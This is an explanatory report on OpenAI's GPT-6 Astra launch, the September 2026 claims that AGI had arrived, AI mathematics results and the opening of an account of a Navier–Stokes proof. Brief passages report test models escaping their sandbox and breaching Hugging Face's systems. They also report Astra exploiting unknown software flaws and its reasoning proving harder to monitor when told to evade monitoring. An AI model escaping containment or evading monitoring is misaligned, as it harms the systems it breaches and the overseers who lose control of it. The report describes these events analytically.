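# The Navier–Stokes proof, the GPT-6 Astra launch and the claims that AGI had arrived, September 2026

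## Before September 2026: what AGI meant, and what AI had done in mathematics

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the AI model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Five days after the launch, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The solution came from an unreleased model that OpenAI described, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". By the end of the month, Agus Hasan had cited the proof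 in the Jakarta Post as a reason to regulate AI without delay, in *The Millennium Prize proof shows why AI governance can't wait* (2026).

Much of the argument that followed turns on the order of events.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets its new model to work on the open ones |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Brockman welcomes reporters to "the AGI era" |
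| 3 September | The mathematician Terence Tao describes how an AI solution of Navier–Stokes could harm the field |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system arrives at its Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | A computer check of the proof finishes |
| 6 September | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, writes that "AGI has arrived" |
| 7 September | Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, publishes a statement about his own related work and his dealings with OpenAI |
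| 8 September | OpenAI announces the proof |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announces his resignation |
| 28–29 September | The Jakarta Post publishes Hasan's article |

The dates of the mathematical work come from OpenAI, and most of the others come from press reports. The date of Huang's post is from The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), that of Buckmaster's statement is from Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, and that of Coxon's announcement is from PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

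Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra when they made their declarations, and OpenAI had not yet announced any proof. A different model produced the Navier–Stokes argument. Astra then spent 17 hours turning the finished argument into a form that a computer could check, so citing the proof in support of the two men's declarations credits Astra with another model's work.

### What people meant by AGI

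The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 article. Sharon Goldman recounted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025) that Gubrud had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence almost anywhere in industry or war. The computer scientists Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss adopted the term in the early 2000s. According to Voss, they meant a system that could "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Other researchers have since set a higher standard, requiring a system to match an expert at every task.

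OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

The same model could pass one of these tests and fail another. To meet the Charter's definition, machines would have to do most kinds of paid work better than people, largely unsupervised. A theorem about fluids counts for little towards that, since very few people make a living by proving theorems. Voss's definition is stricter in one respect, because a system fails if there is a single ordinary task it cannot do reliably. "Generally smarter" comes with no procedure for testing it. A great proof presumably counts towards it, but nobody has settled how much, or how much a blunder elsewhere should count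 against it. Even a paraphrase can change the standard. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". That wording includes systems that only match people, and it leaves out physical work.

Usage has also followed the industry's mood. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that the retreat from the term was meant to avoid regulation. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less about AGI in the principles Altman published in April 2026 than in the Charter. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era therefore brought back a term that OpenAI had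 been backing away from. Huang had used it more freely, and TechSpot (2026) pointed out that he had already declared AGI once that year, citing popular AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) such as OpenClaw.

### The Microsoft clause

For several years the term "AGI" had legal force. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Simon Willison wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that the resulting clause would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Goldman described a narrower clause that restricted Microsoft's access to future technology once OpenAI's nonprofit board declared AGI. In both accounts, OpenAI alone decided whether AGI had been achieved.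 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early.

A contract needs a more precise definition of AGI than the Charter's. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on one in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Under that definition, a model that solved open problems in mathematics would not qualify unless it could also generate those profits.

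The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached, the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would end, and so would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

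The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the AGI clause by name. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported as fact that it was gone. Under the published terms, Brockman's statement four months later did not need a panel's agreement, and no payment depended on it.

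### Prize problems and computer-checked proofs

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, picked seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. According to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it wanted to show the public that mathematics still has an open frontier, encourage work on the deepest questions, and reward historic achievements. Before 2026 mathematicians had settled only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the motion of a three-dimensional fluid can start out smooth and later break down, had been open for roughly 90 years. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it will consider a solution only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted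 it. A proof that first appeared in September 2026 therefore cannot be considered before September 2028.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can shorten one part of this process, the search for errors. An author, human or machine, writes out the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the argument, and a program checks that each step follows by fixed rules of logic. If the check succeeds, the theorem as written in Lean holds. A tired referee can miss a gap in a long paper, and language models are prone to producing such gaps. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading promoter of Lean, told Eva Roytburg for *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) that models bridge missing steps with plausible filler and have no reputation to lose by being wrong.

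Lean cannot check whether a theorem as written is the one its author intended. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, allows an outside force to act on the fluid only if the force is smooth. If the Lean statement omitted that condition, a proof could drive the fluid to infinite speed by pushing it infinitely hard. Lean would accept the proof because every step would be valid, but the proof would not solve the original problem. People therefore still have to read the formal statement and its underlying definitions to confirm that they match the original question, which is much less work than reading the proof. In November 2026 Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community took a day to vouch for both the statement and the proof, as Hamza Faisal reported in *Mathematicians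 Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

A successful check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the argument. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the document or to be responsible for it. It also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain of the proof. The Lean community's verdict the next day answered the doubt about correctness but not the complaint about understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute also distinguishes the two, and wrote in December that the principles behind its rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

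### The results of May to August 2026

In mid-2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Within a year they were answering questions that professionals had failed to answer. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no formal training in the field, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1968. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the people who had tried it before "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

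On 20 May, an OpenAI model produced the result that changed minds, disproving a belief that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and mathematicians had believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. Thomas Bloom, who wrote about the result in a companion paper, said the model succeeded because it started from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and searched for a counterexample, while people had assumed he was right. ThePrint's *AI just solved a problem that's stumped mathematicians for 80 years* (2026) collected the reactions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, advised mathematicians to sit down before reading further, and Daniel Litt, who had found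 the April result only "reasonably interesting", called this the first AI proof that was exciting in itself. Bloom added that human researchers had improved the model's proof. Even Gary Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), subtitled "Always read the fine print", began by calling the result "clearly impressive".

On 19 July, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns when maps built from polynomials, which take each point of a space to another point, can be reversed. In one dimension, a polynomial whose slope is the same non-zero number everywhere is a slanted straight line, so each output comes from exactly one input. In higher dimensions, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope and measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The German mathematician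 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible. Claude Fable's example, a map in three dimensions, has a determinant of −2 at every point but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

Checking an example like this takes only calculation, and a Lean check was complete by the next morning. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, still wanted more: "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Buzzard was delighted, but said AI could not yet do the harder work of producing a delicate 150-page proof, which needs hundreds of steps. Roytburg published those remarks on 21 July, before OpenAI's system arrived at its Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September.

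OpenAI also announced a list of ten problems that Astra had solved or advanced significantly, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, mentioned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). The list could include partial progress, so the figure of ten is weak evidence of how many problems Astra fully solved. One example of partial progress, which OpenAI gave at the launch, was an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. The Foundation expected such work to change very little in daily life, because most famous open problems have few practical uses, but it made an exception for the mathematics behind encryption.

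The two headline results of the summer were both counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes proof is also one, in a sense, because it exhibits one fluid motion that breaks down and so refutes the claim that none does. Humans had posed all three questions, and Buzzard thought machines were "abysmal" at finding good questions of their own.

### Unease before the launch

Mathematicians had begun to organise before AI solved any Millennium Prize problem. In June 2026 sixteen researchers from fifteen universities published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which urged the profession to set rules on transparency, attribution and peer review. Mathew called the change "very rapid and very unsettling", above all for junior mathematicians, who also faced deep cuts in American research funding and fewer doctoral places. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement,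 Tao gave a more specific warning, using Navier–Stokes as his example (reposted in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026). He described a scenario in which a company with enormous computing power technically solves the problem through an automated search but keeps the process secret, so mathematics gains almost nothing.

A second worry was about control. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reported that concern about the pace of AI development had grown since then.

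Before launching Astra, OpenAI determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, and Astra became the first model it placed at that level.

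## 3 to 7 September: the launch of GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI had arrived

OpenAI presented Astra to reporters on Thursday 3 September and released it the same day to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT subscribers were to get access within days. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described it as the most intelligent model in the world and the best aligned, meaning that it follows its users' intentions most closely. Brockman said that the US government had examined the model beforehand and asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) considered this less reassuring than it sounds, because the review was voluntary and the release did not require any agency's approval.

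Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. The claim was Brockman's own, and many reports reduced his remarks to their last line.

### What Brockman and Altman said

Brockman conceded at the briefing that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted both remarks from a report in The New Stack. Brockman committed himself to very little with them, because a feeling can be reasonable and still be mistaken. He also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the launch. "I think it might be about this model," he added, in the longer quotation that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* took from Wired.

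Brockman's firmest statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). The Next Web, citing the Washington Post, reported that he also said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

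That closing line had none of the earlier qualifications, and the headlines came from it. Brockman had given a personal opinion about AGI, a term he did not define. Siegler thought the omission was deliberate, because the term no longer carried any legal risk for OpenAI and the company was free to use it as marketing. He found this flippant and expected it to feed the public backlash against AI, since people would read that AGI had arrived and notice no change in their lives the next morning.

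Altman had talked about AGI in a quite different tone that week, in a long podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, two days before the briefing. Information Age reported that he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He said declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", meaning a steady climb towards AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Yet he also said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and decide it had come.

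Altman had been both more and less definite before. In an earlier interview that Windows Central quoted, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". On 30 August 2026, the Japanese site Ledge.ai reported that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that one could call AGI (*OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し*, 2026). The report put Astra at the level of an intern in AI research.

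Brockman and Altman therefore differed less over Astra than over whether the term AGI was worth using. But their statements are hard to reconcile. If AGI is as poorly defined as Altman said, Brockman told reporters almost nothing about the model by saying that OpenAI had reached it. Altman also forecast AGI for the end of the year. If the term is clear enough for that forecast, he expected AGI months later than Brockman announced it, and in a system that the public could not use.

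### Training and computer use

Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra had required the company's largest training run "by far". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Clark as saying that it was the first time OpenAI had pretrained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, at its Stargate site in Texas. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and uses a very large body of data. Clark said that tests during this stage showed a bigger improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, to Astra than Sol itself had brought.

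The number of chips shows how much OpenAI put into the model but is weak evidence of its capabilities. According to the briefing, Astra was also the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training. This may matter more in the long run. Siegler argued that if AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, this will be far more important than any declaration about AGI.

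Brockman put the most weight on "computer use", the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports his reasoning. Until then, companies had to build a connector for each program they wanted an AI model to use. But every program already has an interface for a general-purpose intelligence, a person with a screen, keyboard and mouse. An agent that can use that interface can in principle attempt anything people do on a computer, without special preparation. Brockman said researchers had discussed the idea in OpenAI's earliest days, and that Astra felt like the first agent able to do it in an extremely useful way.

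This is a better argument for the "general" in artificial general intelligence than a high mark in one subject, because it concerns the range of work a single system can do. According to Axios, OpenAI also said Astra could produce a printed circuit board, a 3D city scene, an animated car transmission and a draft tax return, each in the standard software for the job.

Astra could open every program, but it could not do the work well in all of them. OSWorld 2.0 tests models on computer tasks, and OpenAI used a version that leaves out tasks needing the internet and gives credit for partial success. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. On AutomationBench, one of the tests that OpenAI grouped under professional work, Astra scored only 41.4%, though this was more than double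 Sol's 18.1%.

### The near-perfect scores

OpenAI gave prominence to three other results: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its most difficult level, Tier 4, has problems close to research mathematics, but with definite answers that a computer can check. Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, an older Anthropic model, and 83.0% for Sol, according to the same table on OpenAI's launch page. With Fable 5 already above 90%, the test had little room left to reveal a new kind of intelligence, and it is hard to interpret Astra's last few points as the difference between AGI and earlier models.

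ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack the program. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen these older flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply have been harder, so it is unclear how much of Astra's drop came from not having seen them before. The second test is still the more convincing evidence of progress, because Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on flaws that neither model was likely to have seen. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

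OpenAI gave Astra a critical cybersecurity rating because of these abilities. In expert tests without the usual safeguards, the model used previously unknown flaws to run its own code inside well-protected browsers. OpenAI also admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. It attributed this to Astra having more control over what it writes and needing fewer written steps. TechRepublic reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would hold back from building larger models if its ability to monitor them fell too far.

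### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The 99.9% figure did the most to support talk of AGI, partly because of the test's name. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI tests to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The third test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and how the pieces behave, and plan a route to the goal. The foundation counts the player's actions as well as the levels completed, because a player who needs few actions has learned the game from little experience.

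ARC Prize itself ran Astra on games that it has not released to the public, and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model information, carries out its actions and manages its memory. In the table, "reasoning effort" is the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
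|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's number is genuine, but it is the highest of twelve results. The 98.6% that Franzen reported matches the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort. Forlini gave 66% for the standard harness, but ARC Prize, which ran the test, reported 62.7%.

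The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between turns. With the standard one, the model reasons about the state of the game and chooses an action, then carries only the visible notes it chose to keep into the next turn. Astra was good at taking these notes, reducing each game to a few rules and writing its plans in a private shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moves on two coloured mechanisms. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and condenses the record when it grows too long. In a footnote on its page, OpenAI describes its own setup as a change to two settings that brings the test closer to real use and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

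How much Astra thought greatly affected its score with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the other one. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all of the games and lost marks mainly because it had to reconstruct its thinking from notes at every turn.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated the gap as damaging to OpenAI, but its headline goes too far. The adapter supplies memory and contains no hints about the games, and the people who took the test could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Still, a harness can raise a score a great deal. In August, before Astra's release, Nvidia reported 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by giving Claude Opus 5 elaborate memory and tools. The model scores about 30% without them, and nobody at Nvidia or Anthropic had claimed that it marked a new era.

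The gap also makes OpenAI's comparison with other models misleading. Its table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but neither of those models was tested with the same setup. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is the fairer comparison, and it is still about twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's.

Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it calculated the median number of actions among those who finished. Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient, because earlier systems tended to succeed by trying many more moves. TechRepublic gave the average human tester's score as 48%. If that is on the same scale, even Astra's lower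 score was above the human average.

Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human-level efficiency but does not specify which resource to measure.

ARC Prize called the 99.9% result a major milestone and Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. But it did not draw Brockman's conclusion, and wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, and Astra missed more than a third of the marks with that harness.

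### Huang's post on X

On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang declared on X that AGI had arrived. His post, reproduced in Duprey (2026), *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, began "GPT-6 Astra, trained on ~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Grace Blackwell is a line of Nvidia AI processors, and NVLink72 connects 72 of them so that they work together. Huang continued, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." (OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was its first model trained to reason at length before answering.) He congratulated the OpenAI team and finished with "400K GPUs coming online next".

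The post does not define AGI or mention anything Astra can do. Its evidence is the amount of Nvidia hardware and the speed of progress since ChatGPT. When Huang declared AGI in March, based on OpenClaw's success, he imagined agents that would design online influencers or run digital communities by themselves. According to TechSpot (2026), he also said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. If AGI already existed in March, Astra's training run cannot have produced it.

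Between the two declarations, Huang told investors on Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and then that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". In his view, what mattered to the industry was that AI now did useful work and produced profitable tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, and that more computing power would produce more of them. TechRadar's opinion column *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*, published on 1 September, partly agreed, arguing that the uses people make of today's imperfect AI matter far more than whether it qualifies as intelligent. On 6 September Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

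These remarks can be reconciled if Huang thinks AGI arrives one task at a time, so that the world already has it for some jobs and not for others. But the term AGI was meant for systems that are not limited to particular tasks. The word "general" excludes systems like the chess program that surpassed people at that one task decades ago.

Huang has a clear financial interest. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter he was discussing on the call was $96.22 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and $89.02 billion of it came from data centres. "Compute is revenue," he told investors. A customer's success with 100,000 Nvidia chips, followed by the news that 400,000 more are on their way, is good advertising for the company. TechSpot thought that in both declarations Huang sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips. His interest doesn't make him wrong, but the post gives readers little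 to go on except his authority, which is hard to separate from his interest in selling chips.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Gizmodo reported that it hoped for a valuation above $1 trillion. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Altman's behaviour does not fit this explanation very well, because a company planning to sell investors on AGI would be unlikely to have its chief executive dismiss the idea two days before the launch.

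### Astra and the Charter definition

Brockman and Huang did not say which definition of AGI they were using, so reporters each chose one themselves. Franzen quoted the definition in OpenAI's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which can be tested part by part. The Next Web used OpenAI's looser definition.

The Charter's use of the word "systems" strengthens Brockman's case. A system includes both a model and the software that runs it, so under the Charter it is fair to count the ARC-AGI-3 score achieved with the Provider Adapter harness, which reflects what the two can do together.

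Whether Astra is "highly autonomous" depends on the length of the job. It can work for most of an hour across several programs without further instructions. On longer projects, OpenAI expected people to stay in charge. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research, said at the briefing that users would delegate more complex work "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". OpenAI also trained Astra to wait for the user before making significant decisions, and its monitoring software can halt a task that appears to exceed what the user authorised. These restraints are policy choices and don't prove that the model can't continue alone, since good employees also check with their managers. However, none of the launch evidence showed Astra doing a job with shifting priorities and unclear instructions for weeks at a time.

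Showing that a system can "outperform humans" requires comparing it with them, and OpenAI provided few such comparisons. Its tables compare Astra with other models: Sol, three versions of Claude and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Brockman said that Astra filled in forms and moved through web pages "often at superhuman speed", which describes its speed but not the quality of its work. Astra's clearest win over people was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that nobody is known to play for pay except the testers ARC Prize hired.

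GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the company's own attempt to measure how well models do "economically valuable work", the standard in its Charter. It gives models assignments from a range of professional occupations, and people in those occupations compare the results with an expert's work. TechRepublic noticed that GDPval was missing from the Astra launch materials and called this "an odd omission" given what Brockman was saying. The omission does not show how capable Astra is, since a company may drop a test because the results are poor or because its earlier models have already come close to the top. But it left readers without the most useful figure for judging Astra against the Charter definition.

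Instead of such a figure, OpenAI had testimonials from customers. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, said that in early trials Astra handled legal work as a perceptive lawyer would, separating documents from confirmed records and exposing unsupported assumptions. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said that Astra's code needed fewer revisions before use. Unlike the mathematics and puzzle scores, these testimonials are evidence about paid work. However, OpenAI selected the firms, and those that made a comparison usually compared Astra with Sol.

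The Charter's definition also requires outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work, and it does not restrict that work to a desk. Astra acts only through software, so it cannot nurse a patient or repair a roof. To satisfy the definition, it would have to outperform people at nearly everything done on computers, and computer work would have to make up most of the economy's valuable work. OpenAI showed neither, and some of its own results count against the first. Astra scored 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks and 50.0% on its design tasks. These scores don't suggest mastery, although without human scores on the same tasks they can't show that a professional would do better.

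On that week's evidence, Brockman had not shown that Astra met OpenAI's own published definition of AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, thought the definition was the wrong test anyway. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the Charter's wording favours productivity over things such as care or ethical judgement. She questioned why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all. Her objection has some philosophical force, but it is less effective as a reply to OpenAI, because a company may choose its own goal and the one in the Charter can at least be checked.

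### Critics and defenders

Johnson was more critical of the looser definition, "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans it meant, what an AI had to be smarter at, and with which tools and what kind of memory. The ARC-AGI-3 results illustrate her point well, because a change in memory alone raised Astra's score from 62.7% to nearly 100%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into its Intelligence Index, a rough measure of general ability. Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and about five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) noted that Astra was also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI itself published the index scores, along with results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, where Astra got 57.2% and Fable 5.1 got 65.0%. So by a broad average, the model that Brockman called a generational leap was level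 with the previous generation. A defender could fairly reply that such an average gives little weight to what was new about Astra, above all its ability to learn unfamiliar games from very few moves. But that would support a claim about one important ability, not the claim that Astra was generally ahead.

Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, so this was a prediction. His standard was also stricter than the Charter's and closer to Voss's, under which one ordinary failure disqualifies a system. In much of the September dispute, each side was correct under its own definition of AGI.

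Walsh added that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the capacity to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. Johnson thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge by, and so did not believe that Astra had achieved it. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement, and is as much an argument against a confident "no" as against Brockman's "yes".

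The outside experts OpenAI quoted in Astra's favour were more careful than Brockman. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model had effectively reached human level on ARC-AGI-3, and called it a significant leap. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said one era was ending and another beginning. Neither called Astra AGI in the quotations on the launch page.

Brockman's best defence of the claim was that AGI had arrived gradually. According to Forlini, he told reporters that he had once expected a single great moment, but that AGI had come in bits and pieces. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask which test Astra passed on 3 September. People usually date gradual changes long afterwards and somewhat arbitrarily, and anyone who has to pick a model for the start of this one could reasonably pick Astra. The argument is sensible, but it means the claim could not be tested when it was made.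 It also fits several other models about equally well, including Sol, which matched Astra on the index, and Claude Opus 5, which had cleared the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Nvidia's help a month earlier.

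## 1 to 8 September: what OpenAI's system proved and how it was done

When OpenAI launched Astra, agents running on a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had been working on the open Millennium Prize problems for about two days. The exact wording of the Navier–Stokes prize problem determines whether their proof solves it, and that wording allows a solver more freedom than the usual one-line summary suggests.

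### The equations

For a fluid that cannot be compressed and has the same density everywhere, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇·u = 0

u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure, and both vary with place and time. The first line is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The two terms on the left add up to the parcel's acceleration. The first, ∂u/∂t, is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The second, (u·∇)u, is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it is moving to where the flow is different. For example, water speeds up when it enters a narrow stretch of river, even if the flow past each point on the bank never changes.

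The forces are on the right. The term −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure. Friction within the fluid is ν∆u, where ν is the viscosity and ∆ compares the velocity at a point with the average velocity around it. Friction brings the two closer, which smooths the flow. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second line means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

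The hard part is the balance between (u·∇)u and friction. In a whirl of size L turning at speed U, (u·∇)u is roughly U²/L and friction is roughly νU/L². If the whirl shrinks without speeding up, friction becomes the larger term and smooths the whirl away. But if the whirl halves its size and doubles its speed, both terms become eight times larger and their ratio stays the same.

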